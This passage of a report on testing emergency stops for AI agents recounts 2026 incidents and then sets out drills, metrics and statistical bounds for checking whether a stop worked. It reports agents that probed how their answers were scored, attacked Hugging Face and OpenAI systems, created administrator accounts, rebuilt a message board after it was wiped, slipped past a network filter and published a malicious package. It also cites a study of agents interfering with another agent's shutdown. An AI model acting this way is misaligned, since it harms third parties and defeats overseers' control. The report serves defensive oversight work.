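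OpenAI shut down each agent once it submitted an answer, so some agents deliberately left scripts behind to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers. The scripts would detect the scoring program and post what they found to the board. METR links 351 messages to this technique. Stopping only the agent would have left such a script waiting for the scoring program.

Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, ended it on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access and having Modal, a cloud-computing company, lock them out of a customer's environment that they were using as a base. The last agent action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face also closed the original way in, removed what the agents had installed and rebuilt the affected machines. Without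 that work, programs already on its servers could have kept running after the credentials stopped working.

Of the four switches, Hugging Face shut off credentials and downstream operations, while admission and dispatch stayed open at OpenAI. The remaining agents kept running and tried to interpret the refusals. One told the others that a token was no longer valid. Another took the error to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. If Hugging Face had restored access by mistake, that agent might have resumed its work.

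### The second stop, 19 to 29 July

OpenAI's own stop began six days later, after agents attacked its internal systems.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | None |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation | Dispatch and admission, both closing |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders deleted an administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 the day before | Credentials |
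| 20 July | OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs, and cut research workloads off from the store and, at first, from all outside networks | Admission closed; new outside effects blocked |
| By 23 July | Staff reported that all work using the model family had shut down, and OpenAI locked the models away | Admission and dispatch, for the whole family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | Admission and dispatch, extended to derived models |
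| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family | Admission and dispatch, for the version it had missed |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine that ran the store, and created the administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

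The credentials switch was late, which left the administrator account in place for more than seven hours after the stop began. Anything that still held its login could have used it during that time. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 areas of the store used for messages, and ended six groups of programs that models had started. Those programs needed separate action because they ran outside the evaluation.

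Deleting accounts isn't enough when someone can make new ones. On 19 July, agents that ran a different model and had no part in the original work found key material that agents in the earlier attack had left in the store. They used it to create new administrator credentials. In such a case the company has to replace both the credentials and the key that signs them.

Credentials can also pass between organisations. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. Neither laboratory could have prevented this by stopping only its own agent, so someone had to revoke the token.

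The 29 July entry illustrates an incomplete manifest, which Zhu and Wang's proof can't detect. Six days after staff reported that everything was shut down, OpenAI found a low-traffic version of the model still in service. The earlier report was probably accurate for every workload on the manifest.

OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face attack while cleaning up. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already revoked the credentials (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Tracing what an agent leaves behind is slow, but here it led OpenAI to another organisation it needed to contact.

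### What the reports leave out about in-flight work

OpenAI counts the accounts, message areas and programs it removed on 20 July, but not the tool calls running at 17:37 the day before, the requests still waiting at outside services, or the effects that occurred after the stop began. It also doesn't say how many evaluations it paused in early July, or what happened to their unfinished work. Readers therefore can't tell from its report whether either stop reached quiescence.

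OpenAI does account for one piece of pending work. From 9 July, an agent had arranged for the store to supply altered software in place of a trusted component. The software would have run if the evaluation system had created or restarted a particular kind of test machine, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. A restart, usually the last step in an emergency, could therefore have triggered an effect that the agent had prepared days earlier.

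METR's investigation can't fill these gaps because its agreed scope ended on 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. It provides independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but not about the second stop.

OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has tested that estimate for this incident. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because responders received the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue.

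### OpenAI's stop in September

OpenAI's next major stop began after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026, according to a Press Trust of India report on OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause instead to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

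Stopping one run is enough if the fault is in that run's settings, but if it is in the model, other runs can repeat it, as the July incident showed. Pausing tool use stops dispatch for every affected run without waiting for someone to find out where the fault is. It also stops legitimate work, which is a serious drawback.

Even a pause this broad doesn't withdraw credentials that an agent has already obtained, and it can't recall the query to the chatbot. It also doesn't show what happened to requests that other runs had already sent. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition is sensible, but the people who approve the restart will need to define which safeguards are enough.

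### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April. By the disclosure, the earliest evaluation had probably been over for months, so a dispatch switch would have had nothing left to hold. The remaining job was to find out what the agents had changed.

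One of the models had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Each new installation is another effect that needs nothing more from the agent, and it can happen long after the evaluation has ended and its credentials have expired. If PyPI removes the package, that blocks new downloads, but the owner of each affected system still has to remove the installed copy. Lu states that, in general, a shutdown can stop only activity that the evaluator still controls.

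In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt closes admission, which keeps new agents out of a faulty setup while engineers correct it. It does nothing for the 15 systems, where the important measures were downstream and the systems' owners had to take part.

### Knight Capital: a repair made while orders kept flowing

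In an October 2013 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described an earlier case of operators trying to repair an automated trading system before stopping it. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital began using new order-routing software, which a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which certain customer orders now activated by mistake.

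The old function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also contained the old function, so incoming orders now activated it on all eight servers instead of one.

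Admission and dispatch stayed open throughout. Closing dispatch at the router would have interrupted Knight's legitimate business, but the staff could then have looked for the cause without adding to the losses. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency. Knight's systems had sent 97 internal e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

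Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so its staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. OpenAI's shared login created a similar difficulty. Knight's trades had also passed their commit point, so the firm had to make further trades to close the positions.

The equivalent mistake for the purchasing agent would be to respond to a run of wrong orders at 14:00 by reinstalling last month's version while dispatch is still open. If the old version has a worse fault, the 12 queued tasks will trigger it.

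### A pause that caused an outage when it ended

Reopening a switch can do damage even if the stop worked. OpenAI describes an example, unrelated to agent misbehavior, in a status report on its ordinary service. A protective mechanism paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at the same time, which took several model servers out of service and caused a disruption of about 30 minutes.

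The mechanism had closed dispatch but left admission open, the combination that would leave the purchasing agent with 52 queued tasks. A dispatch switch therefore needs a way to release held tasks a few at a time, as well as recheck them.

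## Drills and tests that show whether a stop works

Knight Capital and OpenAI learned how their stops worked from real incidents, in which every mistake had consequences. A drill, in which an operator deliberately stops an agent running harmless tasks, can expose the same faults.

### Why a success message is not evidence

A success message usually means only that a program received the stop command. As described earlier, an OAuth issuer returns a success code even for a mistyped token, and an MCP server can acknowledge a cancel request and then complete the task. Neither program has checked the supplier's records for a completed order.

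A test therefore has to check the systems where the agent's actions take effect. For the purchasing agent, these are the company's order database, the suppliers' order records and the bank's list of payments. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends using the receiving system's log, because the agent doesn't write it, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim.

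Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical military example in which an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. A test that checked only the screen would pass even though the stop had failed.

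Testers should also keep watching until every timer and credential has expired, and then for as long as an accepted order can take to commit. A test that ended at 14:10 would miss the purchasing agent's 14:30 retry, and the agent's token could still work at some suppliers until 14:45. Testers should keep the logs for months, because some effects are discovered very late. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

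### Lu's independent verifier

Lu proposes that an independent verifier use criteria set in advance to judge whether a safety control works. The verifier uses evidence collected during the run and carries out further tests where that evidence isn't enough.

The verifier's criteria and records need protection from both the agents and the shutdown software. Suppose the shutdown software removes each task from the queue's list when it sends a cancellation request. A verifier that reads the list afterwards will find no pending tasks, even if some are still running. The verifier therefore needs its own copy of the list, made before the stop.

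Checking whether a stop worked can be much easier than doing the agent's work. If an agent chooses laptop suppliers, a verifier can find out whether its process is still running without knowing how to choose one. Lu cautions that this doesn't hold for every safety property, and that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. Readers therefore need the evidence and the unresolved findings as well as the verdict.

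Lu warns that a capable agent may notice an evaluation and change its behaviour. Lu's proposed monitor collects records through a one-way channel, never queries the agent and stores nothing where the agent can read it. In a drill, the test orders should look like ordinary ones to the model. The runtime can add an identifying mark when it sends each order, so the model never sees the mark.

### The stand-down drill

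Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a test it calls a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. Both checks are necessary because an idle agent may still hold a valid token. The article argues that an agent should have no system access until the organisation is sure the agent will obey an order to stop.

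The article also recommends that organisations test agents together, citing the agents that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through a message board. Tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. For example, a test of the purchasing agent alone would leave out the backup server that resumes its unfinished orders when the agent stops responding.

An agent may also interfere when another agent is about to be shut down. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff that tested 17 models for this behavior. Agents interfered in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs and 8.4% of the control experiments. The environments were controlled, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to rely on single-agent tests.

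Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. The test takes place before the agent's credential reaches its fixed expiry time, because an expired credential would be invalid whether or not revocation worked.

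Some organisations rehearse an emergency only by talking it through, which security staff call a tabletop exercise. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes these exercises in its preparation phase. They can reveal that nobody knows who is authorised to stop the agent, but they can't show whether a retry scheduled for 14:30 will still run after the stop.

### A test plan for the purchasing agent

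The test plan uses marked orders for an item that doesn't exist, sent to a supplier that has agreed to record them and ship nothing. Each order has a unique mark that identifies the run and the order's position when the stop begins:

- **Before admission:** the request reaches the runtime just after the switch closes.
- **In the queue:** the runtime has admitted the task, which is due to start at 14:02.
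- **In a running call:** the call has passed the supplier's credential check and is waiting just before its commit point.
- **With a delegated agent:** the other company's agent has accepted the job and will place the order after five minutes.
- **In a scheduled retry:** the supplier's test system has rejected the first attempt, and the next is due at 14:30.

The queued task starts at 14:02 because the supplier in the earlier example has a 60-second cache and could accept a revoked token until 14:01:05. An order during that time would result from this known delay, not a broken switch.

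The testers write down the expected results before they start, as Khan did. They vary only the switches, much as Zhu and Wang varied only the stopping measures. In this table, the supplier's fence acts at the commit point, and the other company honours cancellations.

| Position of the marked order | All switches open | Only admission closed | Only dispatch closed | Only credentials closed | Only downstream closed | All four closed |
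|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before admission | Order | No order | No order | No order | No order | No order |
| In the queue | Order | Order | No order | No order | No order | No order |
| In a running call | Order | Order | Order | Order | No order | No order |
| With a delegated agent | Order | Order | Order | Order | No order | No order |
| In a scheduled retry | Order | Order | No order | No order | No order | No order |

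The test also fails if an order doesn't appear where the table expects one. If only admission is closed and the queued order never arrives, the admission switch may be pausing the whole runtime. Nobody would notice this in an emergency, but if operators closed admission before maintenance, the queue would never drain.

Each switch also needs its own test, because testing all four together can let a working switch hide a broken one. With all four closed, the fence would reject the queued order even if the dispatch switch did nothing. The company would discover the broken switch only when the agent used a supplier without a fence.

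For the same reason, the testers should repeat the plan with a supplier that has no fence. With only the downstream switch closed, every marked order should go through except the delegated one. With all four switches closed, the running call should still place its order, and the test passes only if the stop's final report accounts for that order.

After each run, the testers use the recovery credential to cancel any marked orders. This also tests whether the credential works and whether the supplier accepts cancellations made with it.

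### Control runs

The column with all switches open is the control run. The testers leave the switches open but follow every other step of the drill, so all five orders should arrive. If none does, the test can't detect a failed stop. The testers may be watching the wrong database, or the supplier may be rejecting the marked orders as invalid. Without a control run, either problem would look like a successful stop.

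Observation can also fail during the stop. Suppose the fence blocks the tester's access to the order records along with the agent's orders. The tester then sees no orders, whether or not any have arrived. To catch this, another system, such as invoicing, can send a marked entry under separate authority during every run. If the tester doesn't see that entry, either the observation has failed or the stop has blocked healthy work.

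### Adding faults

A stop that works on a quiet afternoon may fail when something else is broken, so the plan adds four faults.

**The control plane is unreachable.** The testers cut the dispatch check's connection to the control plane at 13:59:50, just after the check renews its 60-second lease, and close the switch at 14:00:00. Allowing for a clock error of up to one second, no call should start after 14:00:51. The testers then restore the connection and confirm that the check reads the closed setting before it releases anything.

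A similar test would suit OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the software running OpenAI's research models checks with a central service whether each job may continue. If the service is unavailable, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI says it can prevent further model output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, and attributes the delay to cached authorisations. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results showing how the system performs under different conditions.

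**The runtime restarts during the stop.** The testers restart the runtime at 14:00:05, while the switches are still closing. It should load the closed settings before the queue. If the settings existed only in memory, the switches may be open after the restart. Two orders with the same mark would mean the restart repeated a step. The testers should also restart the control plane, which needs to keep the record that an operator closed the switches.

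**The supplier has cached the token.** Just before the revocation takes effect, the testers send a harmless lookup so that the supplier caches its approval of the token. They then send marked orders at intervals and record the last one the supplier accepts. Without a request before the revocation, the supplier has no cached approval to reuse, and the test misses the delay between revocation and refusal.

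**An endpoint does not answer.** A test version of the other company's agent accepts the job but never replies to the cancellation. The job's status should then be unknown, and the downstream switch should still show "closing". If it shows "closed", the test has failed, even if no order ever arrives. The testers can also have the job place its order an hour later to see whether the company's follow-up finds it.

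Testing six switch settings without a fault and with each of the four faults separately takes 30 runs. Testing every combination of four switches and four faults would take 256. The 30 runs are a sensible start, and the company can add combinations of faults that have a common cause, such as a network failure that makes both the control plane and a supplier unreachable.

### What to measure

Four measures describe the result of a drill:

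- **Time to last effect** is the time between the stop command and the last effect of the stopped work.
- **Late effects** are, in a drill, those that commit after the display shows "closed".
- **Unknown items** are pieces of in-flight work whose outcome nobody has established by the end of the observation period.
- **Healthy work lost** is the amount of legitimate work by other agents and systems that the stop prevented.

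Suppose the operator gives the command at 14:00:00 and the display shows "closed" at 14:00:20. Marked orders commit at 14:00:03, 14:00:12 and 14:00:47. The other company never reports what happened to one job. The invoicing system finishes 57 of a fixed batch of 60 invoices, compared with all 60 in the control run. The results are one late effect, one unknown item, three lost invoices and a time to last effect of at least 47 seconds, because the unknown job might still place an order.

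The company should report the four figures together, because it can improve one without improving the stop. If the display waited until 14:01 to show "closed", the drill would record no late effects, but the same three orders would still go through. Marking the silent job as "cancelled" would also misleadingly reduce the unknown items to zero.

Mismatched clocks can also hide a late effect. If the supplier's clock is 30 seconds slow, its log records the 14:00:47 order at 14:00:17, three seconds before the display showed "closed". The testers should compare the clocks before each drill.

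A stop's effect on healthy work matters because a stop can do more harm than the problem it was meant to contain. Drawing on the work of AWS's customer incident response team, Saul (2025) explains in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that killing an agent can corrupt data in other systems, and that customers often improvise because nobody has worked out which business functions depend on which component. Saul recommends estimating the business cost of each containment option in advance, and a drill can supply part of that estimate.

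Drills should separately measure the time before the stop command. In OpenAI's September incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request to the outside chatbot, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. According to CIOL, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were unsure whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically. A drill timed from the stop command would have left out nearly all of that delay.

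Control Room's 35 seconds also doesn't include the time someone takes to decide. The limit applies to model output, so a research process can keep running after the 35 seconds are up. The time to last effect could therefore exceed 35 seconds even when Control Room works as designed.

Some drills should be unannounced, so that they test whether the person on call knows how and when to use the switches, as well as whether the switches work. *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends both announced and unannounced tests by outside experts. That advice covers security controls in general, but it also suits emergency stops.

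### What repeated success proves

If a stop fails with probability p in each drill, and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Drills without a failure | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
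|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Even after 30 drills without a failure, a stop could still fail almost one time in ten, though its true failure rate may be lower. If the true rate were above 9.5%, 30 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

One failure in 30 drills raises the bound to about 15%. If the company then repairs the fault, the count starts again because the system has changed.

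At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years. A script can run them in a night, but the runs may not be independent. If the script always sends the stop command ten seconds after the tasks start, it tests the same moment 300 times. The five marked orders in one drill don't count as five drills either, because they all depend on the same command.

Even well-randomised drills often miss rare timing faults. Suppose the runtime reads the dispatch switch one millisecond before it starts a call, and starts one call every second. A stop command sent at a random time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in that gap. The chance that 300 drills all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. A test that pauses the program in the gap finds the fault on the first attempt, much as Santos-Grueiro's paused write request did in Kafka. A company needs both methods, because a deliberate pause can only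 test a gap that someone has thought of.

The bound also holds only if the next emergency resembles the drills. An agent or attacker looking for a way around the stop doesn't choose moments at random and may use the same gap every time.

Drills on one configuration are weak evidence about another for a similar reason. A company might complete 300 clean drills with an asynchronous ordering tool and then replace it with a blocking one, which Khan's probes showed can keep running after a cancellation. The 1% bound from those drills would apply only to the old version.

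### Production and replicas

A replica is a separate copy of the system, connected to test suppliers instead of real ones. It is the right place for the fault tests and for hundreds of repetitions, because a failed stop there does no damage. It is also safer for testing an agent that tries to escape. The October 2026 practices from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA allow using AI systems to attack controls only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

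A replica usually matches what its builders believe the production system contains. At Knight Capital, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. A replica built from the installation plan would have had the software on all eight, so drills on it would not have revealed the missed server. Replicas also tend to lack ordinary traffic, undocumented shortcuts and the real suppliers' caches.

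American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes the consultant Sumeet Chabria as saying, "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." This is too strong if it means replica tests have no value, but a company that has never tested its switch in production is still relying on its own description of the system.

For the purchasing agent, the company could run the full plan on a replica before giving the agent any real permissions. It could then run a few drills in production with marked orders, at a quiet hour and with the suppliers' agreement. The agent's spending limit can stay low until those drills succeed. Tsipursky likewise recommends expanding an agent's authority only after tests succeed and any failures are fixed.

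### When to test again

Lu requires a new check whenever the relevant configuration changes. For the purchasing agent, that would include:

- a new model or a new version of the runtime;
- a new tool, or a change in how an existing tool runs;
- a new supplier, subagent or other route to an effect;
- a change to permissions, token lifetimes or caches;
- a repair after a failed drill or a real emergency.

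Repeating all 30 runs after each change would take a lot of work, and staff might start to skip them. The company can instead repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect. A new supplier, for instance, calls for the credentials and downstream tests but probably not the admission test. Lu considers it an open research problem to determine which earlier findings a team can safely reuse. A short drill with all four switches closed is therefore a sensible minimum after any change.

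A supplier may lengthen its cache or remove a fence without telling its customers. Only tests on a fixed schedule can detect such changes, so the company should repeat the production drills every few months even if it has changed nothing itself.

### Checks before a restart

The three US agencies' practices also cover restarting after an incident. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but most of the advice suits companies that only use agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the steps. The organisation rebuilds from verified copies of the model, code and tool settings, and fixes the weaknesses the agent exploited. It confirms that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It also checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example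 by replaying what the agent did, and records the remaining risk.

For the purchasing agent, those checks could take this form:

1. Rebuild the runtime from verified copies, with all four switches still closed.
2. Replay the events that led to the stop on a replica, and confirm that the new controls catch them.
3. Send a marked order under the old authority, and confirm that the order database refuses it and the log records the refusal.
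4. Place an individual hold on each of the 12 queued tasks.
5. Issue a new credential, reopen the switches for marked orders only, and stop the agent again.
6. Give the results to the people who approve the restart.

The fifth step matters because a switch must be open before anyone can test whether it will close. Without the individual holds, the 12 real tasks would start along with the marked ones.

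A successful replay is limited evidence that the new controls work, because it repeats the same actions in the same order. A live agent may try something else when a control refuses an action. After OpenAI wiped the message board in July, newly started agents built another. The company should also give the agent its original goal and let it work freely on the replica with the new controls in place.

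### How often organisations test

No company appears to have published the results of a full drill on its working agents, with counts of the actions that took effect after the stop and the items whose status was unknown. Existing surveys record what people say their organisations do or could do, and several come from companies that sell related products.

The closest evidence on whether stops work comes from *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing*, by the data-security vendor Kiteworks. It reports that only 21% of organisations had a formal kill switch, and that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their termination process from start to finish. The other 77% may have tested once or often, and the figures don't show whether the tests succeeded.

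ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people for research published in March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour. In an hour, the purchasing agent's 12 queued tasks and the 14:30 retry could all place their orders.

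Two other surveys concern recovery, which is a different ability from stopping. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports a poll of more than 300 IT decision-makers by Keepit, a backup company. Of those polled, 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested the plans monthly. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers with support from Rubrik, which sells data-recovery software. Only 30% said they had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover all agents or types of incident.

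Outside checks may become more common. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order asking for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. Financial Express reports that the order also calls for continuing independent verification that the shutoffs work. Any published results should include the control runs and the failures, because a list of successful stops omits most of what another organisation needs to judge the shutoffs.
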